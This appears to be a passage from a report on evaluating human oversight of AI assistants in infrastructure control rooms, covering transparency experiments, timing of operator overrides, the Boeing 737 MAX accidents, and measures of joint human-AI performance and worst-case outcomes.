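Most experiments on transparency did not use actual operators. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, of which 12 used non-experts, typically students or local residents, and more than half concerned military tasks.

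*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is the main exception for control rooms. It reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the more transparent displays showed its activity next to the relevant equipment. Some also gave spoken messages. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures during a cold start of the plant, and two additional displays showed which step it was on, what it had done and whether there were any alerts.

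According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex when the automation of components was transparent. Operators reported better situation awareness when the system's messages named the failed equipment and gave the reason for the failure, but not when they only named the equipment.

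These benefits disappeared with the automated procedures. The extra displays made no difference to goal achievement, workload or situation awareness. Operators also detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information, plausibly because they watched the automation instead of the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

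The experiments predate today's AI, but the difference between their displays is relevant to the switching assistant. A note about the advice beside line B on the grid map resembles the design that worked, while a separate window describing the AI's progress resembles the one that did not. Because the third experiment changed the type of automation along with the display, the experiments cannot isolate the display's effect, and an evaluator would have to test both designs with the same AI.

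### Ship navigators

Navigators had a more positive experience with a system that proposed how to avoid collisions and groundings. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's output in 16 traffic situations, half simple and half complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the design drew on observing and interviewing 11 navigators and on workshops with five.

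More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder regardless of the display, but with more transparency navigators could understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.

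The experiment tested whether navigators could interpret the system, not whether they would take over when it was wrong. A later study gives some reason for concern that they might not. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) used SAGAT with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the displays that helped them project what would happen next, but extra information did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making.

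### Air traffic controllers

In MAHALO, a European research project, 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden worked with an AI that advised them how to turn aircraft to prevent conflicts. Westin and colleagues had usable data from 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts themselves, and the researchers used these solutions to create advice that matched either each person's habits or the group's. A third kind came from a model that searched for an optimal solution without using the controllers' preferences.

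The researchers combined each kind of advice with three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the third also explained the solution in words, including the AI's target distance between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, seeing every combination in two different conflicts.

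Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded less favourably to advice when they had more information about it. Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays made it easier to see when the AI's intended distance differed from the controller's own preference. In one conflict, controllers with preferences close to the optimal model's typically kept its distance unchanged when they saw the fullest display, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

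This lower acceptance may mean that the explanation worked. A controller who learns what the AI is aiming for and prefers something else has a reason to change the advice, and Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should support informed decisions rather than acceptance. But the experiment varied how well the advice suited the controllers, not whether it was dangerous, so it does not show whether the displays would help them catch errors. The controllers also saw each of the two conflicts nine times, so they needed an explanation less and less.

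### Conversation and dashboard in drone security

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. The 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI had classified 14 of the alerts correctly and six wrongly. A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, a third could consult a dashboard of charts, and a third could ask a language model about the verdict. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but this does not make them comparable to trained operators.

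| Explanation | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Right decisions | Relative self-reliance (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Conversation | 89% | 71% | 0.11 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the conversational group did barely better than the 70% that participants would have scored by always following the AI. That group also abandoned nearly all of its correct initial answers when the AI disagreed.

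The averages allow a rough reconstruction of people's decisions. If each decision was simply to accept or reject the AI's verdict, both groups with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 right verdicts, compared with 10.6 in the group without explanations. Of the six wrong verdicts, the dashboard group and the group without explanations each accepted about 4.2, and the conversational group accepted about 4.8. The explanations therefore helped people accept good advice, but neither kind made them better at rejecting bad advice.

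Participants nevertheless rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). These differences and the three-point difference in accuracy are small. Still, an evaluator who chose the interface with the higher ratings would have picked the one where people more readily gave up right answers. Nguyen and colleagues think that fluent answers may have discouraged participants from checking the evidence. They suggest making users compare the AI's claim with a chart before confirming a decision, but have not yet tested this.

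The researchers also chose the alerts so that the AI's displayed confidence did not indicate whether it was right. This forced participants to consider the explanations, but the experiment therefore does not show how people would use explanations together with an accurate confidence display.

### Fitting explanations to the time available

An explanation that improves understanding can still arrive too late or take too long to read. Suppose operators need 40 seconds to understand a recommendation and 70 seconds when the display includes the AI's reasons. The difference hardly matters to an operator with 30 minutes to decide. But if line A has just failed and the operator has five minutes to respond, four other alarms that need a minute each would leave only 60 seconds for the recommendation. That is enough time to understand it without the reasons, but not with them.

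Evaluators should measure how long operators take to correctly answer a question about the advice after it appears. They should report the slowest times along with the average, and test under realistic workload. Vogl and colleagues found that their transparent panel increased the aviators' workload, but the navigators, who only had to interpret one system, reported no increase.

Controllers may prefer less information. Zou and Borst describe ARTIMATION, another European air traffic project, which compared the AI's plain proposal with two displays that explained how the AI reached it. Controllers preferred the plain proposal because of time pressure. They thought explanations would be valuable in initial training, but during real operations they wanted them hidden by default and still accessible.

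Hiding explanations until operators request them works only if operators know when to ask. An operator who has no reason to suspect that a breaker position is outdated will not check how old the reading is. A reasonable compromise would be to always show the age of the data and any unusual conditions, and to provide the detailed reasoning on request. Evaluators could then plant errors that only the detailed reasoning reveals and record how often operators open it.

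Some failures will remain even when operators understand the AI in time. Van de Merwe notes that transparency has limited effect without a means of control. For example, an operator may see within a minute that a switching action will overload line D, but that won't prevent the overload if the AI has already started the action and the operator can't stop it.

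## Measuring whether operators can override the AI in time

The reliance measures above cover overrides in which the operator rejects or changes a recommendation before anything happens. Stopping or reversing an action already under way is harder, because the damage grows while the operator finds out that something is wrong. The most important result is *r* from the pass mark calculation, the share of accepted dangerous errors that operators reverse in time. Evaluators have to measure each step of an override separately to find out why operators fail.

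### The steps of an override

In a simulator trial, an operator approves a switching action that relieves line B. Twenty minutes later another line fails, and the new connections overload line D. The operator has to notice the overload, work out that the switching contributed to it, decide to intervene, carry out a replacement action and check that the grid is safe again. The table shows invented results for 40 such trials.

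| Step | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detection rate, and time to detect | 32 of 40 overloads noticed (80%) |
| Diagnose | Share of correct diagnoses, and time to diagnose | 26 of 32 correct (81%) |
| Decide | Share of operators who choose to override, and time to decide | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| Act | Share of actions that take effect before the limit, and time to act | 20 of 24 (83%) |
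| Restore a safe state | Share of replacement actions that leave the grid safe, and harm done meanwhile | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Operators succeeded at least 80% of the time at every step, but they completed only 18 of the 40 overrides (45%), short of the earlier requirement that they reverse at least half in time. A faster override control could have made at most four more trials succeed, while a better warning about line D might help with the eight overloads that nobody noticed.

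The example assumes that a wrong diagnosis always ends in failure. In practice, an operator might wrongly blame the wind, reduce a wind farm's output and relieve line D anyway. Evaluators should count this as a successful override but still record the wrong diagnosis, because the same operator might approve the same switching action the next day.

Successful overrides can also have harmful effects. If line D carries 110% of its limit for 13 minutes before the operator relieves it, the excess adds up to 130 percentage-point-minutes. At 120%, it would be 260. This measure is rough because heating rises faster than the load. The replacement action may also do harm. If the operator disconnects 60 megawatts of customer demand for half an hour, those customers go without 30 megawatt-hours of electricity.

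The simulator's log records when an operator gave a command, but not when they noticed or understood the problem. Asking "Do you see anything wrong?" would alert them, so evaluators can time detection by the operator's first visible response, such as opening the display for line D. To check whether the operator understands the problem, evaluators can have someone playing the shift supervisor phone and ask for a short report. The supervisor should make the same call in scenarios where nothing is wrong, so that the call isn't a clue.

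### A 15-minute time budget

Protective equipment will disconnect line D after 15 minutes of overload. If operators take an average of 4 minutes to detect the problem, 5 to diagnose it, 1 to decide and 3 to act, they have 2 minutes left:

*margin = time limit − (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act)*

*margin = 15 − (4 + 5 + 1 + 3) = 2 minutes*

The time to act has to include the time the action needs to take effect. Lowering the output of a wind farm might take only three minutes. But reversing the original switching action would take ten minutes, as in the earlier example, so the override would take 20 minutes and come five minutes too late, even with an "undo" button that worked perfectly.

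Nuclear safety analysts use a similar breakdown. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that also separates out the delay before operators receive any cue. On the power grid, if measurements took two and a half of the four minutes to reach the screen, the operator would have taken only one and a half minutes to notice the overload. Training could shorten only the time the operator took, and the developer or the utility would have to deal with the measurement delay.

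Where possible, evaluators should time operators performing real actions instead of asking them how long the actions would take. For the manual actions that nuclear operators take during a fire, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as they can. It also requires the actions to be feasible and reliable. One operator relieving line D in 13 minutes shows that an override is feasible, but evaluators need many trials to show that operators can do it reliably.

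Some time limits are too short for any operator to meet. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the process. For the switching assistant, an automatic check before the action starts would be better than an override that operators cannot complete in time.

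### Why the average time is misleading

Operators can have a two-minute margin on average and still often miss the deadline if their times vary widely. If total times average 13 minutes and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 16% of overrides will take longer than the 15-minute limit. With a standard deviation of 1 minute, only about 2% will. For 95% to finish in time with the 2-minute standard deviation, the average would have to fall to about 11.7 minutes. Real response times often include a few very slow ones, so a bell curve may be too optimistic.

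A group with a better average can even be more dangerous:

| Group | Total times in ten trials (minutes) | Mean | Finished within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 13, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 13.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 17, 18, 20 | 12.0 | 7 of 10 |

The second group is faster on average but loses line D three times. Finishing in 8 minutes instead of 13 reduces the stress on the line but doesn't make up for another trial that takes 20 minutes.

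Averages also leave out operators who never noticed the problem, because they have no finishing time. If operators respond in 16 of 20 trials and finish 14 of them in time, the success rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Dividing by the 16 trials with a recorded time would raise it to 88%.

Careful operators make *r* hard to measure because they accept few errors that need reversing. If they accept eight of 80 planted errors, they have to reverse at least seven in time to show that the true rate is above one half, even if the trials are independent. Evaluators can get more data from actions that were safe when the operator approved them but became dangerous when something else on the grid changed. They should report these trials separately because the operator did not overlook an error.

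### Calls to colleagues and other control rooms

The time budget applies only if the operator can act alone. If they need the consent of a neighbouring control centre and the call takes three minutes, the total rises from 13 minutes to 16, which exceeds the 15-minute limit, and the override fails. A call of average length, 90 seconds, would fit within the two-minute margin. But if one call in four takes more than two minutes, the operator will be late a quarter of the time, even if everything else takes exactly 13 minutes. Sending a field crew to operate a switch by hand would probably take more than 15 minutes on its own.

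Evaluators should include realistic waiting times in the script for simulator exercises. The person playing the neighbouring control centre tends to answer at once and already knows the situation, whereas an operator on a real shift may be on another call and will need an explanation. If coordination uses up the time available for an override, the two control centres could agree in advance which actions either may take first and report afterwards.

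Calling in a more experienced colleague also takes time. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's captains how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls them. The captains gave an average of 2.9 minutes for emergencies, but some said they needed up to ten. In their most stressful calls, they had an average of 8.1 minutes, which is enough for the average captain but not for one who needs ten. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

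These figures come from memory rather than measurement, and they include the walk to the bridge. The captains found the officer's handover effective in 27 of 37 stressful situations, but found the bridge's automatic messages and alarms effective in only 18. A grid operator who takes over from an AI may not have a colleague to explain what has happened.

### A working control, authority and judgment

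Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override the AI. This could refer to three different abilities, which evaluators need to test separately.

The operator first needs a working override control. Engineers can test it without operators, for example by stopping the AI at 50 different points in a switching sequence and checking whether the grid is safe each time. Stopping halfway could be worse than finishing if one breaker has opened and another has not yet closed.

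Operators also need the authority to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists principles for organizing oversight, including that overseers know they may override and that doing so does not harm their careers. A control room that ranked its staff by how many recommendations they processed per shift would discourage overrides, even if its written procedures allowed them. To test whether operators understand their authority, evaluators can ask them which actions they may stop without permission and compare the answers with the rules. They can also count the trials in which an operator diagnosed the problem correctly but waited for approval. In the earlier example, two of the 26 operators who diagnosed the problem did not override, and interviews could show whether they felt they lacked the authority.

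Finally, the operator has to judge when an override is necessary. Bainbridge pointed out that if engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the computer and the operator disagree. She thought operators could check only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable, because they couldn't repeat its calculations in real time. This limit matters less when the operator can test a proposed switching action in an independent simulator, and more when the AI weighs hundreds of forecasts to choose between two actions that both look safe.

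*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. This could improve operators' judgment, but evaluators have to test them on errors that weren't in the training.

### Needed, needless and missed overrides

The rate at which operators override the AI is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Operators may rarely override the AI because it is nearly always right or because they don't check it, and they may override it often because they catch many errors or because they dislike the tool. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those overrides would be weak evidence of how well the automation worked.

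*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, a survey of research on autonomous ships by Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, describes three mistakes a remote supervisor can make: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over when necessary, and taking over at the wrong time. An evaluation can classify every AI action in a similar way. In the following example, two control rooms each override 20 of 200 actions, and 20 actions in each room need an override.

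| Outcome | Control room 1 | Control room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed override, in time | 16 | 5 |
| Needed override, too late | 1 | 3 |
| Missed override | 3 | 12 |
| Needless override | 3 | 12 |
| Operator rightly left the AI alone | 177 | 168 |
| All overrides | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

The override rates are identical, but the first control room dealt with 80% of the dangerous actions in time and the second with 25%. The second also interrupted 12 of 180 safe actions, or 6.7%, compared with 1.7% in the first. As with reliance, evaluators need both the percentage of dangerous actions dealt with in time and the percentage of safe actions interrupted.

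As with wrong advice, experts should decide before the test which actions need an override. They should base this on what the operator could have known at the time, including facts the AI lacks, such as whether a repair crew is in the substation. Some operators take control because they agree with the AI's plan but want to carry it out sooner. Counting this as a rejection of the plan would be misleading, and a button that starts the plan immediately may be all these operators need.

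Evaluators therefore have to record the reason for each override as well as the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 ship simulator study by Vagale and colleagues that logged when, why and how operators switched to manual control, and collected interviews and ratings afterwards. A control room could do the same by asking for a one-word reason at the time, such as "unsafe", "late" or "preference", and leaving the details until after the trial, because a longer form would use up the time operators have left to act.

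The log should also record when the operator returns control to the AI. Zhang and colleagues describe a hazard analysis method that covers actions people take too early or too late, stop too soon, or continue for too long. If an operator restarts the AI before anyone has corrected the faulty breaker position, the AI may repeat the same dangerous action.

### Why taking over from automation is difficult

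Bainbridge mainly argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they are least prepared for. When something goes wrong, operators may need to take unusual actions to control the process, so they should be more skilled and less busy than usual. But if they have only been monitoring, they have had little practice and know less about the current state of the process. The gradual loss of skill has to be tracked after deployment. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In the line D example, an operator who has not been following the grid has at most 15 minutes in total, including the time needed to catch up.

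Automation can also delay detection. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Her paper is an argument based on process plants of the time, not an experiment. Her argument applies more to an AI that runs the grid under supervision than to an assistant that gives four recommendations a shift, because an operator using the assistant still does most of the work.

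Later experiments mostly support Bainbridge. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. They considered the degree higher if the automation did more of a task or went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, performance tended to be better when everything worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

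The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. A grid assistant crosses this boundary when it recommends a remedy for the overload on line B instead of only showing the overload. In the studies that crossed it, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Most studies used students. The analysis also ranked results by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many minutes an operator would lose. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible but wrong switching action.

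Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear simulator experiments described earlier, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. An evaluator could accept this and still treat the meta-analysis as a good reason to test overrides more thoroughly when an assistant begins to choose actions.

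### The first failure

People are likely to respond worst to an AI's first failure, because until then they have seen only good results. Bainbridge thought that operators would not monitor automation effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

As with the first planted error, evaluators should report the first override separately. Suppose 24 operators each face five harmful actions. Twelve operators reverse the first action in time, and the whole group reverses 82 of the 96 later ones. The overall success rate is 78%, but the rate for the first action is 50%. If the live AI makes ten dangerous recommendations a year and eight operators share the shifts, each operator sees only about one a year, so the 50% rate is probably closer to what would happen on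 a real shift.

An experiment in remote ship supervision comes fairly close to measuring first failures. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave each of 32 participants, who were either trained navigators or gamers, only two chances to intervene. The automation detected the first critical event and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to respond after watching passively for 5 or 30 minutes.

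Participants did worse when they had less time, when they supervised three ships instead of one and when they had no decision support. Longer monitoring affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The experiment cannot show how someone would respond after a year of good advice, since nobody monitored for longer than half an hour. The handover also always came first, so the difficulty of detecting an event oneself is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

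Operators can take much longer to detect faults when they supervise several systems. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one person to supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. Without an alarm, a fault that began just after the supervisor turned to the next ship could go unnoticed for 50 minutes. If one person supervised six parts of a power grid in the same way, an overload that disconnects a line after 15 minutes could do so before the supervisor noticed it.

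Accurate AI creates a further difficulty. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers had people oversee an AI's decisions to find out which goals overseers could realistically achieve. They told participants that organizations use such systems only if they are very good, which makes the remaining errors hard to find, and that the evidence shows people cannot improve the systems' accuracy. The briefing concerned decisions such as those about loans and court cases, where an overseer may never see the consequences of an error. A grid operator who misses a bad recommendation may get a second chance when line D turns red, if enough time remains.

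### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when designers assume that people will override a system correctly. The software involved, MCAS, followed fixed rules and did not use AI. It acted without asking the pilots, so it more closely resembles an AI that acts unless someone stops it than one that only gives advice.

A faulty sensor could lead MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the motor, and then adjust the tail by hand.

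The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement, act immediately to counter it and follow memorized procedures. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not get the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off, including a shaking control column and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

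A faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on three flights, and the crews responded differently each time:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Noticed the pattern, used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned | The crew flew on by hand and landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
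| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches while the tail was still out of position | All 157 people on board died |

A raw count of overrides would wrongly rank the crew of Lion Air 610 as the most successful. They countered MCAS more than 20 times, but each override dealt with only one movement and left the cause in place. The Ethiopian crew apparently stopped MCAS but still had to pull back on the controls to keep the aircraft level. About half a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Their override failed at the last step, which is restoring a safe state. The crew that landed had also turned the motor back on too early, but had time to correct the mistake.

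The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports and did not fully analyze the pilots' actions. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. In a press release, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which lacked clear direction on how manufacturers should consider multiple alerts.

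The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, developing better methods to test assumptions about pilots' responses, and setting design standards for tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

Evaluators can test whether operators override a control-room AI in time by simulating the fault that causes its error. If a measuring device at a substation fails, for example, the switching assistant may recommend a harmful action while two other systems report conflicting readings and a neighbouring control centre phones to ask what is happening. Inserting only the wrong recommendation leaves out these other demands on the operator's attention. Evaluators could run comparable trials both ways. If operators reverse 18 of 20 harmful actions in time without these demands but only 9 of 20 with them,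 the second result should decide whether the control room can rely on an override.

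## Measuring workload and joint performance

Besides reliance and override, evaluators have to measure *joint performance*, the result that the operator and AI achieve together, and *workload*, the mental and time demands on the operator. An assistant can pass the reliance and override tests without improving how the grid runs. Operators may reject its dangerous advice in time but gain little from the rest. They may also benefit from the assistant only by exhausting themselves.

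### Three baselines and two gains

Evaluators need results from comparable scenarios under three conditions: operators with their present tools, the AI alone, and operators with the AI. The present tools should include any simulator and forecasts operators already use, because removing them for the test would make almost any assistant look useful.

To test the AI alone, evaluators can have the simulator automatically carry out the AI's top recommendation, with a rule for when it recommends nothing. Scoring the advice the AI gave during the operators' sessions is not enough, because each operator's actions changed the grid conditions for the AI's next recommendation. The AI-only baseline is useful even to a control room that would never let the AI act alone.

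The three results give two gains:

*gain over the operator = operator with AI − operator with present tools*

*gain over the better of the two = operator with AI − the higher of operator with present tools and AI alone*

Suppose the operator in the earlier 100-case example also works through 100 comparable cases without the AI and is right in 72. The developer then releases a stronger version of the AI:

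| Version | Operator with present tools | AI alone | Operator with AI | Gain over the operator | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 80 | 83 | +11 | +3 |
| Stronger | 72 | 90 | 86 | +14 | −4 |

The stronger version helps the operator more, but the control room would now get four more decisions right if it carried out every recommendation without review. A developer could truthfully report the gain over the operator working alone as progress, but that figure by itself would not show that the operator now rejects right advice more often than wrong advice.

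Researchers call a gain over the person *augmentation*, and a gain over the better of the person and the AI *synergy* or *complementarity*. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if it makes smaller errors than both the person and the AI. The first version would qualify, but only because the operator rejected wrong advice nine times and right advice six times. Chance could easily produce that difference, so evaluators should report the size of the gain and its uncertainty.

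### How often people and AI outperform both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses 370 results as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. If operators' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

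People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

One group of researchers used the same experimental design to test people on two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

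In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a grid operator would. But the results varied greatly, and most tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, so the averages cannot predict how a particular control room would perform. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used AI that sorts cases into categories.

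The same three researchers turned to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the studies and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
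|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals in the second row overlap too much to show that teams have become worse. The newer figure is also based on only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes, because few studies tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, which is one more reason to test real operators.

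A better model improves joint performance by less than its own score suggests. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, raised their performance by an average of 16 percentage points, and the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them than when the models worked alone. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, participants consistently performed worse than they could have by making the best use of a diagnostic aid, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

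Some human-AI teams outperform both people and AI working separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants who managed stock with a language model scored an average of 0.534, about 10% more than the better baseline's 0.484. Participants without the language model still had recommendations from conventional optimization software, so the experiment measured what the language model added to that software.

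### Keeping the operator when the AI does better alone

A control room may have good reasons to keep the operator involved even if the AI alone makes more correct decisions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends identifying what the human and the AI each contribute, such as different information or objectives. For example, a grid operator may know about a repair crew that is missing from the AI's data. If no test scenario includes information that only the operator has, the test leaves out part of the operator's contribution and makes the AI alone look better than it is.

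Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) also argue that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose that in the earlier example of a double substation outage, the AI alone makes the right decision in 2 of 20 trials, and the operator using the AI does so in 13. In ordinary cases, the stronger version of the AI from the table is right 90% of the time alone and 86% of the time with the operator.

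If all errors did equal harm, double outages would have to make up about 7% of cases before the operator's help outweighed the extra mistakes. But if an error during a double outage does 50 times as much harm, the break-even share, *s*, is much smaller:

*0.04 × (1 − s) = 50 × 0.55 × s*

This gives one case in about 690. With 1,200 recommendations a year, two double outages would justify keeping the operator. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the benefit, so evaluators should repeat the calculation with less favourable figures.

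Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) note that people often get the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons, and question whether this is appropriate when the machine is more reliable. Operators who are accountable for a decision may still be unable to catch errors. If the law requires a human decision, whether the tool is worth using should depend on how much better operators perform with it than without it. Comparing the joint performance of operator and tool with that of either alone, whichever is better, shows how much room there is to improve how operators use the tool.

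The control room could also let the AI handle ordinary overloads and leave double outages to the operator. Evaluators would then have to test whether the AI hands over the right cases, and whether operators who no longer practise on the easy problems can still solve the hardest ones.

### Choosing outcomes that matter to the infrastructure

Counting right decisions is convenient, but a control room has to keep the power on at a reasonable cost. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make a similar argument about medical AI. They want evaluations to go beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. For infrastructure, suitable outcomes might include:

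| Sector | Safety and supply | Cost and service | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Size and duration of limit violations, unserved demand | Cost of changing power stations' output | Switching actions |
| Railway | Breaches of safety rules | Passenger delay, cancelled trains, energy use | Changes of route |
| Air traffic | Losses of separation, smallest distance between aircraft | Delay, extra fuel | Instructions to pilots |
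| Nuclear plant | Time outside operating limits | Lost generation | Manual interventions |
| Water system | Time below minimum pressure, homes without water | Pumping cost | Pump starts and valve changes |

Control effort matters because an assistant could prevent every overload by switching constantly, which would wear out the breakers and give operators more actions to check.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. If one dispatching plan delays a train with 400 passengers by 5 minutes and another delays a train with 30 passengers by 20 minutes, the first plan is better in train-minutes (5 against 20) but worse in passenger-minutes (2,000 against 600).

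Outcomes often conflict. The Europe's Rail report *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) examines how the settings of automatic trains balance safety, punctuality, energy efficiency and comfort. Similarly, a grid assistant might save money by running lines closer to their limits. Evaluators can combine such outcomes into one penalty score, as the US laboratory PNNL did in a study with grid operators, but the weights determine how much saved money can offset an overload. It is safer to set separate pass marks for safety and compare costs only among tools that meet them.

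Measurement also has to continue long enough to capture the later effects of accepting advice. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which chess players received highly accurate advice on moves but played worse after following it. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A grid operator who accepts an unusual switching action may likewise have to manage an unfamiliar network for the rest of the afternoon. A test that ends when line B is back within its limit will miss any mistakes that follow.

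### Why averages hide the worst cases

Suppose operators complete 100 scenarios with their present tools and 100 comparable ones with the AI, and evaluators measure unserved demand in megawatt-hours:

| Result | Present tools | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average per scenario | 4 | 3 |
| Scenarios with any unserved demand | 40 | 5 |
| Average of the worst five scenarios | 14 | 60 |
| Worst scenario | 15 | 200 |

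The AI improves the average and makes interruptions much rarer, so control room staff who saw only the first two rows would probably approve the tool. But in one scenario the loss is 200 megawatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 homes use in five hours.

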